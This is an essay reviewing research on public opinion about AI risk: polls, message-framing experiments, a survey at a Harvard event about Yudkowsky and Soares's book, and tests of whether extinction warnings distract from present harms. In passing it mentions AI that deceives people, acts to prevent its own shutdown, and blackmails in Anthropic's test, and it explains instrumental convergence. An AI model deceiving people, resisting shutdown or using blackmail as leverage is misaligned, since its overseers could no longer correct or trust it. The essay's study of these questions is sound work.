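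Bryson Gillette's respondents read long descriptions of advanced AI before giving their opinions. In one, they read that many AI researchers believe expert-level systems could lead to superhuman ones within months or even weeks. The description also mentioned great benefits, but it was still something like a short warning, so the answers are a poor guide to what people think before anyone warns them.

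The choice of sample can also distort poll results. The AI Policy Institute, using opt-in web panels that anyone can join, found that concern rose with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over. Other pollsters found the reverse. AP-NORC reported more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. In the Wisconsin survey, 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 called AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44 percent of those 65 and over.

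The questions may explain some of this. A student who finds AI both exciting and dangerous won't look worried if a poll asks her to weigh excitement against concern. Young people's answers in opt-in polls are also somewhat suspect. Roser cites one such poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3 percent.

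### A choice experiment in seven countries

The best evidence from outside the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war, and chose the better one in each.

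Every proposal had three features, which a computer set at random: whether it aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote it, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Because of this randomization, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

Safety mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56 percent of the time against 44. This understates the preference, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and one of them had to win. If *p* is the share who picked safety when they had a real choice, then

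0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56, so *p* ≈ 0.61

Many people choose innovation when it is described fairly. Lundgren and Tallberg found a clear split of about 61 to 39, but it was much closer than the AI Policy Institute's 78 to 8. Both of their options included some rules. They described the two aims in similar neutral language and told people about AI's benefits as well as its risks.

The other preferences were about a quarter as strong and varied by country. For example, people in Brazil slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. In China, the preference for safety was so weak that it could be due to chance.

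The results on international rules are more awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but people in China preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A treaty to halt AI would depend on those two countries more than any others. It wouldn't necessarily be unpopular there, since people can accept an international rule without preferring one, and 55 percent of American voters supported shared international standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

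About 39 percent of participants failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions properly, but the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded them.

### Why worry and support go together

People who think AI is riskier also want more regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found this across their seven countries. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock et al., 2025) reports the same pattern in a 2023 American survey, where people who perceived more risk were more likely to support both slowing AI down and banning some kinds of it.

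Neither study tested whether a frightening book would increase support for regulation, though that seems to follow from their findings. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, but they only measured how risky respondents already thought AI was at the start of the survey. Their claim that perceptions of risk "shape" preferences therefore goes further than their experiment can support.

Something else could cause both the worry and the support. Take an invented group of 1,000 people, half of whom distrust technology companies. Among the distrustful, 80 percent worry about AI and 80 percent want regulation. Among the trusting, both figures are 40 percent. Suppose also that worry has no effect on anyone's view of regulation, so that within each half, worried and unworried people support it equally:

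| | Worried people who want regulation | Unworried people who want regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust companies | 320 of 400 | 80 of 100 |
| Trust companies | 80 of 200 | 120 of 300 |
| Everyone | 400 of 600 (67%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

A pollster would find support 17 points higher among the worried, even though frightening the rest would change nothing.

Distrust of AI companies is common enough to matter. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust, which deals with this explanation, but they couldn't control for things nobody measured, such as a bad experience with a chatbot or a general dislike of change. The influence could also run the other way, if people who already want to rein in big companies are quicker to believe that their products are dangerous.

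Bryson Gillette's report says that people who know more about what AI can do are more worried. Among those with high scores on its quiz, 79 percent saw possible extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who had followed popular AI warnings would have been more likely to know this, so the score partly measures exposure to those warnings.

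Even if worry does cause support, a warning can raise support this way only by making people more worried, and people who buy a book warning about AI may be worried already. Researchers can address this by randomly choosing who sees a warning. They also need to choose a policy with enough room for support to grow. Because 86 percent of voters already favour an off switch, a warning could add at most 14 points, and an experiment might find no effect only because nearly everyone already supported the policy it tested.

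## Do warnings change beliefs about risk, and do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

A warning about AI can raise people's estimates of the danger within an hour, though often only slightly. A few lines of counterargument may reverse the effect. Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about harms such as bias and job loss. Critics also say talk of extinction takes up the time of journalists, funders and legislators, but no experiment seems to have tested that.

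### An evening at Harvard

Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which would be to give *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a random half of a large group and compare the two halves' beliefs afterwards. The closest substitute is a survey by Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, at a Harvard event about the book on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin raised objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

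Audience members answered a version of the 2023 AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment before and after the event. For this version, they were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same band.

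The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups started with similar estimates, so the experts didn't stay put because they were already near the top of the scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make more of the objections. They may also have heard Soares's case many times before. Or it could be chance. If each expert had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, the probability that none of the ten would do so is

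0.78^10 ≈ 0.08

or about one in twelve. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when someone who had just changed their mind might have remembered knowing less than they did.

AI specialists' views also changed little in a small experiment. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 specialists and gave each a randomly chosen text. The texts included an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could easily have been due to chance.

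The specialists' familiarity with the argument can't fully explain this result. Sixty-three percent of Field's specialists had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the term for Bostrom's point that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, or knew only the name, so Russell's argument should have been fairly new to most of them. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large effect.

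The Harvard survey has more serious problems. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and its average estimate was already about 50 percent before the talk, compared with a median of 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The survey had no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Although it was anonymous, some attendees may have given higher numbers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. The speaker also co-wrote both the book and the study.

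The answer bands also make the result less precise. Kestin and Soares treated every answer as the midpoint of its band, so a move from 59 to 61 percent counted as 20 points, while a move from 41 to 59 percent counted as zero. The jump in the median looks dramatic because it crossed a band boundary. The 6.4-point rise in the mean is a better but still rough guide.

The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 percent. An hour of conversation about a technology that doesn't exist yet doesn't seem enough to justify that increase, especially since the moderator spent part of the hour raising objections.

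### One argument at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports a poll of about 570 Americans who hadn't come to hear a warning. The poll had four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, rated it, and estimated the chance again. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and didn't check it carefully for errors.

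In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. At Harvard, 33 percent raised their estimate and 7 percent lowered it. The Harvard audience had a full hour, a live speaker and a subject they had chosen, and it is unclear which of these made the difference.

People's answers in the poll also varied by chance. Those who used a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Chance variation should move about as many people up as down. At Harvard the split was 29 to 6, so the event probably changed what people said, though there was no control group to confirm this.

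AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. Like the others, it was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, yet only two others did worse at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant gave one of the arguments four out of five but cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Asking readers whether they found a book convincing may therefore be a poor way to find out whether it changed their minds.

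Counterarguments made a large difference. In the first round, each argument came with a short list of objections, and 21 people lowered their risk estimates while only 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the arguments and objections. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so a more capable AI would dominate humans. An objection to it is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't dominated them.

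Only 40 people took part in that first round, but the result matters for books. Someone who reads Yudkowsky and Soares spends several hours with their argument and may not meet a good objection until weeks later, in a review or an argument with a friend. The poll presented the argument and the objection together, so it doesn't show whether an objection would still work after that delay.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because campaigners use it constantly. The likely reason is that the appeal included 5 percent as an example of the risk experts see, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11. As a reader commenting on the results pointed out, many participants would have had to lower their estimates to agree with the experts, and some may have done so. Quoting Geoffrey Irving's figure of about 50 percent might well raise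 estimates instead.

The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about familiar human failings: people using AI to impose a future others would hate, AI making catastrophic weapons easier to get, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a powerful new agent with its own goals, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares make, ranked lower. The 500 participants were split across eleven arguments, so only about 45 people read each one, and another poll could easily produce a different order.

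### Does it matter if AI sounds human?

People often complain that popular writing on AI describes software as though it were a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes what readers believe. Most of the 815 American participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Some read versions with human-like wording. For example, they read that nobody fully understands how models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

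Human-like wording had no detectable effect on whether people believed humans might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues found that their results were about seven times more likely if the wording made no difference than if it did. For language models alone, this ratio, called a Bayes factor, was only about two, which they count as inconclusive. Years of headlines about what AI "wants" could still change beliefs, even if reading such wording in one sitting doesn't.

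Another 97 participants read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained part of a report on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail test. Afterwards, their opinion of AI's effect on society was 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and they had less faith in safety testing. Readers of the neutral packets became slightly more positive on both questions.

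Oddly, the Doomsday readers' belief in loss of control seemed to fall. But the questions had changed. Before reading, people said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they faced stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group:

| What people read | Change in belief in loss of control |
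|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 |
| Doomsday packet | −0.14 |

Belief fell least among the Doomsday readers. They ended up between 0.15 and 0.61 points higher than the changes in the other groups would suggest, so the warnings may have strengthened their belief. Hou and colleagues analysed the Doomsday group on its own and called the result inconclusive. The comparison with other groups is also rough, because the neutral packets weren't all equally neutral. For example, a page about film suggestions probably doesn't make readers think of AI that can't be switched off.

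### The distraction argument

If warnings can change beliefs, they might also draw people away from something else. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in order to disagree with it. The charge is common, but the people who make it seldom spell out how the distraction is supposed to happen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it like this:

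1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate debates about AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
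3. So talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. They aren't neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

They accept that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. ChatGPT was probably the main cause, but the warnings could still have made a smaller contribution. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists reasons to expect warnings to attract investment, including that a product that might end the world must be powerful.

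Swoboda and colleagues argue that AI executives already had influence because they had money. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their own industries, and they did so by playing down risks. Critics could accept this and still object that fear gives AI executives an extra advantage, because they can tell regulators that only they understand the danger well enough to help.

There is little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, the company took it offline and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, whereas a company that wanted people to be afraid would have let them talk. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public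 would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people tend to ask for more of it.

Swoboda and colleagues' best evidence concerns politicians. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples show that politicians didn't stop caring about present harms, but not whether they would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues justify by arguing that international meetings suit global dangers.

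Inferring distraction from the four effects assumes that attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another. It could instead reduce attention to topics unrelated to AI, such as sport or tax reform. Even some critics see a possible benefit. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* considers extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but grants that discussing it draws policymakers' attention to AI safety.

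Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased text out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which is fair, but evidence for it could be lacking because few people have looked.

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the AI safety community used to have the opposite fear, that taking up ordinary concerns such as job loss and surveillance would push existential risk out of legislation. The article suggests that these concerns may instead be what gets existential risk discussed at all.

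### Three experiments with headlines

The simplest version of the distraction argument is that an individual who reads about extinction will worry less about bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

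One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, only about existential risks. A second group read five only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

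Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, the question was how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this could mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second they therefore asked separately how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings:

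| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
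| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The last column is stricter because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had affected nothing at all, about

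69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

of the tests would still have come out below 0.05.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, the same change as if 28 in every 100 people had moved up one step and the rest had stayed put. That is a modest effect, though it came from only five headlines.

If extinction warnings distracted people from present harms, this would show up as a negative number in the last seven rows, and only one row has one. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 only just misses the usual cut-off, so it is a weak reason to dismiss the result. The third experiment is a better reason for doubt, because it was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen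 at random. Its results imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, a range that excludes a fall of 0.42. However, it had no British participants, so it can't show whether Britons react differently.

In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of what we would expect if it distracted them from those harms. The warnings may have made AI seem more dangerous in general. The increase in ratings was weaker in the third experiment and was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

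Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, these ratings would mean that a threat to humanity's existence is no more serious than biased software, so some participants were probably reporting how worried they felt rather than how bad each outcome would be.

Hoes and Gilardi therefore give good evidence that extinction warnings don't crowd out individuals' concern about present harms, at least among Americans in the minutes after reading a few headlines. They also asked about petitions and policies, but those results bear more on political support than on belief. Their design can't show what happens to someone who reads about extinction every week for a year.

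### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

Some readers overstated the finding. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cited it to conclude that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the question still open for funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas.

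A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but institutions may have to choose between the two because their space and money are limited. Suppose a newspaper has room for ten stories about AI a week, and the number about extinction rises from one to four. Unless the editor finds more space, the number about everything else falls from nine to six. Bias could then get less coverage even if every reader responded as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did. If McCombs and Shaw were right that the public learns which issues are important from the news, people could eventually come to see bias as less important too.

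In a crowded newspaper, headlines about existential risk replace headlines about immediate harms, or the reverse. The closest test of this in the experiments would be a direct comparison between people who read the existential headlines and people who read the immediate ones. Comparing the existential headlines with no headlines shows the effect of adding a warning without removing anything.

Extinction warnings probably did not displace coverage of present harms on a large scale across the press as a whole from 2022 to 2024, because existential risk appeared in only 7.2 percent of the articles that described a harm from AI. September 2026 would be a better test, because a weekly count of coverage could show whether stories about bias, fraud and job loss became rarer or editors made room for them alongside extinction warnings. Researchers would also need to check what normally happens to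 AI coverage when one big story dominates the week.

The claim about money comes from groups such as AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. It says in a position paper that those who focus on superintelligence receive "outsized resources" because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Swoboda and colleagues answer that funders have continued to support organisations working on AI ethics. Both could be true, since a charity's grants might hold steady at $1 million a year when they would otherwise have doubled, and its accounts wouldn't show the loss. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to compare funders who took up existential risk with similar ones who didn't, and see how each group's grants for work on present harms changed.

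*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) reports a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical harms that some influential international initiatives focus on. This is evidence about what is on governments' agendas, but it doesn't show that extinction warnings put the hypothetical harms there, or that documented harms would otherwise have taken their place.

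Legislators would be the easiest of the three to study by experiment. A researcher could send a briefing on extinction to a random half of a parliament's members and one unrelated to AI to the other half, then count how often each member raised bias, fraud or job loss over the following year. If the first group raised these harms less often than the second, critics would have the evidence of crowding out that they have lacked since 2023. If it raised them more often, that would suggest extinction warnings help campaigns against present harms.

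## Which framings raise support for which policies?

When Americans have to choose between warnings about AI, they prefer ones about jobs and children to ones about extinction. Extinction warnings can still raise support for policy. In one experiment, articles about an AI catastrophe raised support for a federal regulator, and the most frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most. Warnings about jobs make people more supportive of government intervention for at least a few minutes, but in the largest experiment they had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition.

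Liking a message, supporting a policy and taking action are different outcomes, and most researchers have measured only one or two of them. Someone can find a warning gripping and still oppose the law its author wants. Large majorities already support most safety rules, so campaigners may gain more by getting supporters to act than by finding new ones.

### Choosing between messages

Trippenbach and Scala of the Seismic Foundation, with colleagues, surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages about AI would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), compares 18 short messages, three on each of six themes.

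They used best-worst choice, which pollsters also call MaxDiff. Each screen showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most compelling and the least compelling. Everyone did this 15 times, so each message came up about

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times

per person. The method stops people from rating everything highly, as they often do on a five-point scale. It is also efficient. Someone who says that A is the best of four messages and D is the worst has settled five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C.

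Messages about jobs did best, followed by the three about children, which did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. Respondents tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and, most of all, existential risk. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, existential risk came fourth of the six themes, although the abstract says it did worst "across all demographics".

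Three messages aren't much to judge a theme by. People disliked one of the three mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," enough to pull down the whole theme's score. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

A ranking like this also can't show that a message has no effect. People choose one best and one worst message on every screen, so some messages must rank low even if all of them work well. Suppose four messages would get 40, 38, 36 and 34 people in every 100 to sign a petition, and another four would get 4, 3, 2 and none. If people judged their own reactions correctly, both sets would produce a clear order, but the order alone wouldn't show that the worst message in the first set was far better than the best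 in the second. To find out whether extinction messages work, researchers would need to ask two groups to sign a petition, one that had read the messages and one that had read nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that such risks "fail to mobilize concern or action".

A message's low average appeal may not matter much to a protest movement. The march that Yudkowsky and Soares hope to hold in Washington needs 100,000 people, fewer than one in 2,000 American adults. A message that strongly moved a small minority could draw that many, even if it bored nearly everyone else.

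The ranking doesn't show which policy a message would help, either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain. They hope that anger about chatbots harming children will lead to laws that require safety tests before release and independent audits, and make AI companies legally liable, which could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But they admit that legislators might stop at age restrictions.

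### Fear and hope

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction framing's poor result to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the team concedes that it has no direct evidence of these effects in the case of AI.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, done for a master's degree at Oxford. It suggests that a frightening article can have more than a little effect, so people may not shut out all talk of death. A control group read no article, and the other participants each read one of three she had prepared. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused it or because it got out of control. The fearful article stopped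 there, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article did the most to raise people's estimates of existential risk. On a scale from 1 to 7, the share who chose 7, "extremely high", was 9 percent, compared with 2 percent in the control group. The share who chose 1 was only a third of the control group's. Johanna then asked about two policies:

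- **A federal agency** that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.
- **A six-month pause** on some AI development. Here the fearful article had the strongest effect. People who felt more hopeful after reading were less likely to support a pause.

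The result for the pause makes sense, because someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to support a pause. It would also create a problem for campaigners who want both policies, since the tone that raises the most support for one might not work as well for the other.

Johanna suggests that the hopeful article did well at raising support for regulation because its readers found it more credible and thought regulation would work. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. She randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs, so people who already trusted regulators may have been both more hopeful and more supportive. She also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could have made the difference. She asks readers to be cautious because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

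Even so, her results don't contradict the ranking by Trippenbach's team. A message about extinction can raise support even if a message about jobs raises it more.

The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI risk or bring it up in conversation within six months, though no one checked whether they did.

### A politician's speech about jobs

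*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Participants read a short speech by an invented politician, or no speech at all. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. A balanced speech combined the two, and none of the speeches mentioned extinction.

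Of the people who read no speech, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic speech raised it by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but only 2.7 in Germany, where chance could explain the increase.

"Intervene" could mean either banning AI or subsidising it. Battiston and colleagues therefore also let participants choose any number of nine policies, and sorted those policies into five groups. The table shows how much each speech changed support, in percentage points, among the 10,877 participants who said they had been paying attention.

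| Policy | Pessimistic speech | Balanced speech | Optimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax on firms that use robots | +2.4 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| Limits on big technology companies | +2.5 | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| Redistribution, such as a minimum wage or universal income | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Education and training | +3.3 | +5.1 | +5.7 |
| Tax credits for innovation | +0.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |

As one would expect, a pessimistic speech raised support for the robot tax, and an optimistic one raised support for the tax credits. But support for limiting technology companies and support for redistribution each rose by about the same amount whether people had read that AI would ruin workers or that it would make everyone better off. So it would be misleading to attribute those increases to the pessimistic message.

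Perhaps any speech about AI makes people think the government should act, so they select more policies. Alternatively, the people who read a speech may have been more patient than the control group, because they had to pass a quiz on it before they could continue, and some gave up. Battiston and colleagues reweighted their data to correct for differences in age, gender, education, income and employment, and the results held up, but they couldn't correct for differences in patience.

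The experiment is also limited in what it can show about AI safety, because its list of policies did not include safety tests, a pause or a treaty. "Limits on big technology companies" covered breaking up monopolies and stronger rules on matters such as privacy and facial recognition.

Any effect of the speeches seems to have worn off. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in support for intervention in general or for any particular policy. With about 750 people per group, they could have missed an effect that had shrunk to two or three points. In the meantime, Donald Trump had also won an election and the German government had collapsed, which gave people other things to think about. A book might have a more lasting effect than a three-paragraph speech because its readers spend hours with the argument,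 but this experiment gives no reason to assume so.

### Saying yes and signing

After the policy questions, Battiston and colleagues offered three real petitions on the website Change.org. One asked politicians to promote AI, one asked them to protect workers from it, and one asked for both. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign one. At the end of the survey they got a link to the petition they had chosen, and 320 people, or about 3 percent of the sample, signed. So of those who had said they would sign, only about

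320 / (0.43 × 11,418) ≈ 6.5 percent

did, or one in fifteen.

The rest may have been sincere despite the gap. The polling company wouldn't allow the link to appear straight after the question, so people reached it only after finishing the survey, when they may have just wanted to leave. Still, many people who say in a poll that they will take political action probably won't, and the same applies to the intentions in Johanna's experiment.

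People who read the optimistic speech were 3.0 points less likely to say they would sign something, and people who read the balanced one were 3.5 points less likely. For the pessimistic speech, the best estimate is a rise of 0.8 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The paper's subtitle, "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential", is true of the optimistic and balanced speeches but not of the pessimistic one, which most resembles a popular AI warning.

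In all three speeches, the politician promised to deal with the matter, which might have made signing a petition seem less necessary. Popular authors usually tell their audience that nobody will deal with it unless readers get involved. An experiment could easily compare the two endings.

Participants over 65 reacted differently. The pessimistic speech made them 7.7 points more likely to choose the petition to protect workers. The researchers examined many subgroups, but this effect is about four times its standard error (the typical amount by which chance alone would shift such an estimate), so luck is an unlikely explanation. The result also fits the message test by Trippenbach's team, in which people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to warnings about jobs and children. People this age are the least likely to lose a job to AI themselves, so they may be worrying about their children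 and grandchildren.

Of the 320 signatures, 52 percent were for the balanced petition, 36 percent for the one to protect workers and 12 percent for the one to promote AI. In the control group, the first two had been about equally popular when people only had to say which they would sign. People may become more moderate when they sign something publicly, or people with moderate views may be more likely to follow through. The researchers couldn't match names on Change.org to participants, so they couldn't tell which speech worked best.

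### Making a risk feel personal

Reading about the whole economy didn't make people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment more worried about their own jobs. Anelli and colleagues (2025), in an unpublished study that Battiston and colleagues summarise, tried a more personal warning by showing workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos shifted support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

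If that holds up, the kind of job warning matters. A speech about the economy mostly made people want government to step in generally, whereas a demonstration on someone's own work affected their views on AI policy in particular. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including their participants and their policy questions.

Even when AI threatens voters personally, politicians may not gain much by campaigning on it. Battiston and colleagues also cite Borwein and colleagues (2024), who found that promising to protect workers from AI and automation doesn't win candidates votes the way promising to protect them from offshoring does. Perhaps people find it easier to be angry with a foreign competitor than with software they use themselves.

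Extinction is harder to make feel personal, because no one can be shown a video of it happening where they work. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that may help. Participants answer questions about their lives, and an AI uses the answers to start a story in which some event affects them. They then continue the story themselves for about six minutes while the AI suggests phrases. The team tested this on two subjects, neither of which was AI risk. In one story, cuts to science funding meant a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist. In the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life.

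Some participants instead read a story by an expert, and others used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much more effective the personal story was than each alternative, in standard deviations.

| | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue feels closer than after the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
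| Issue feels closer than after unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More policy support than after the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
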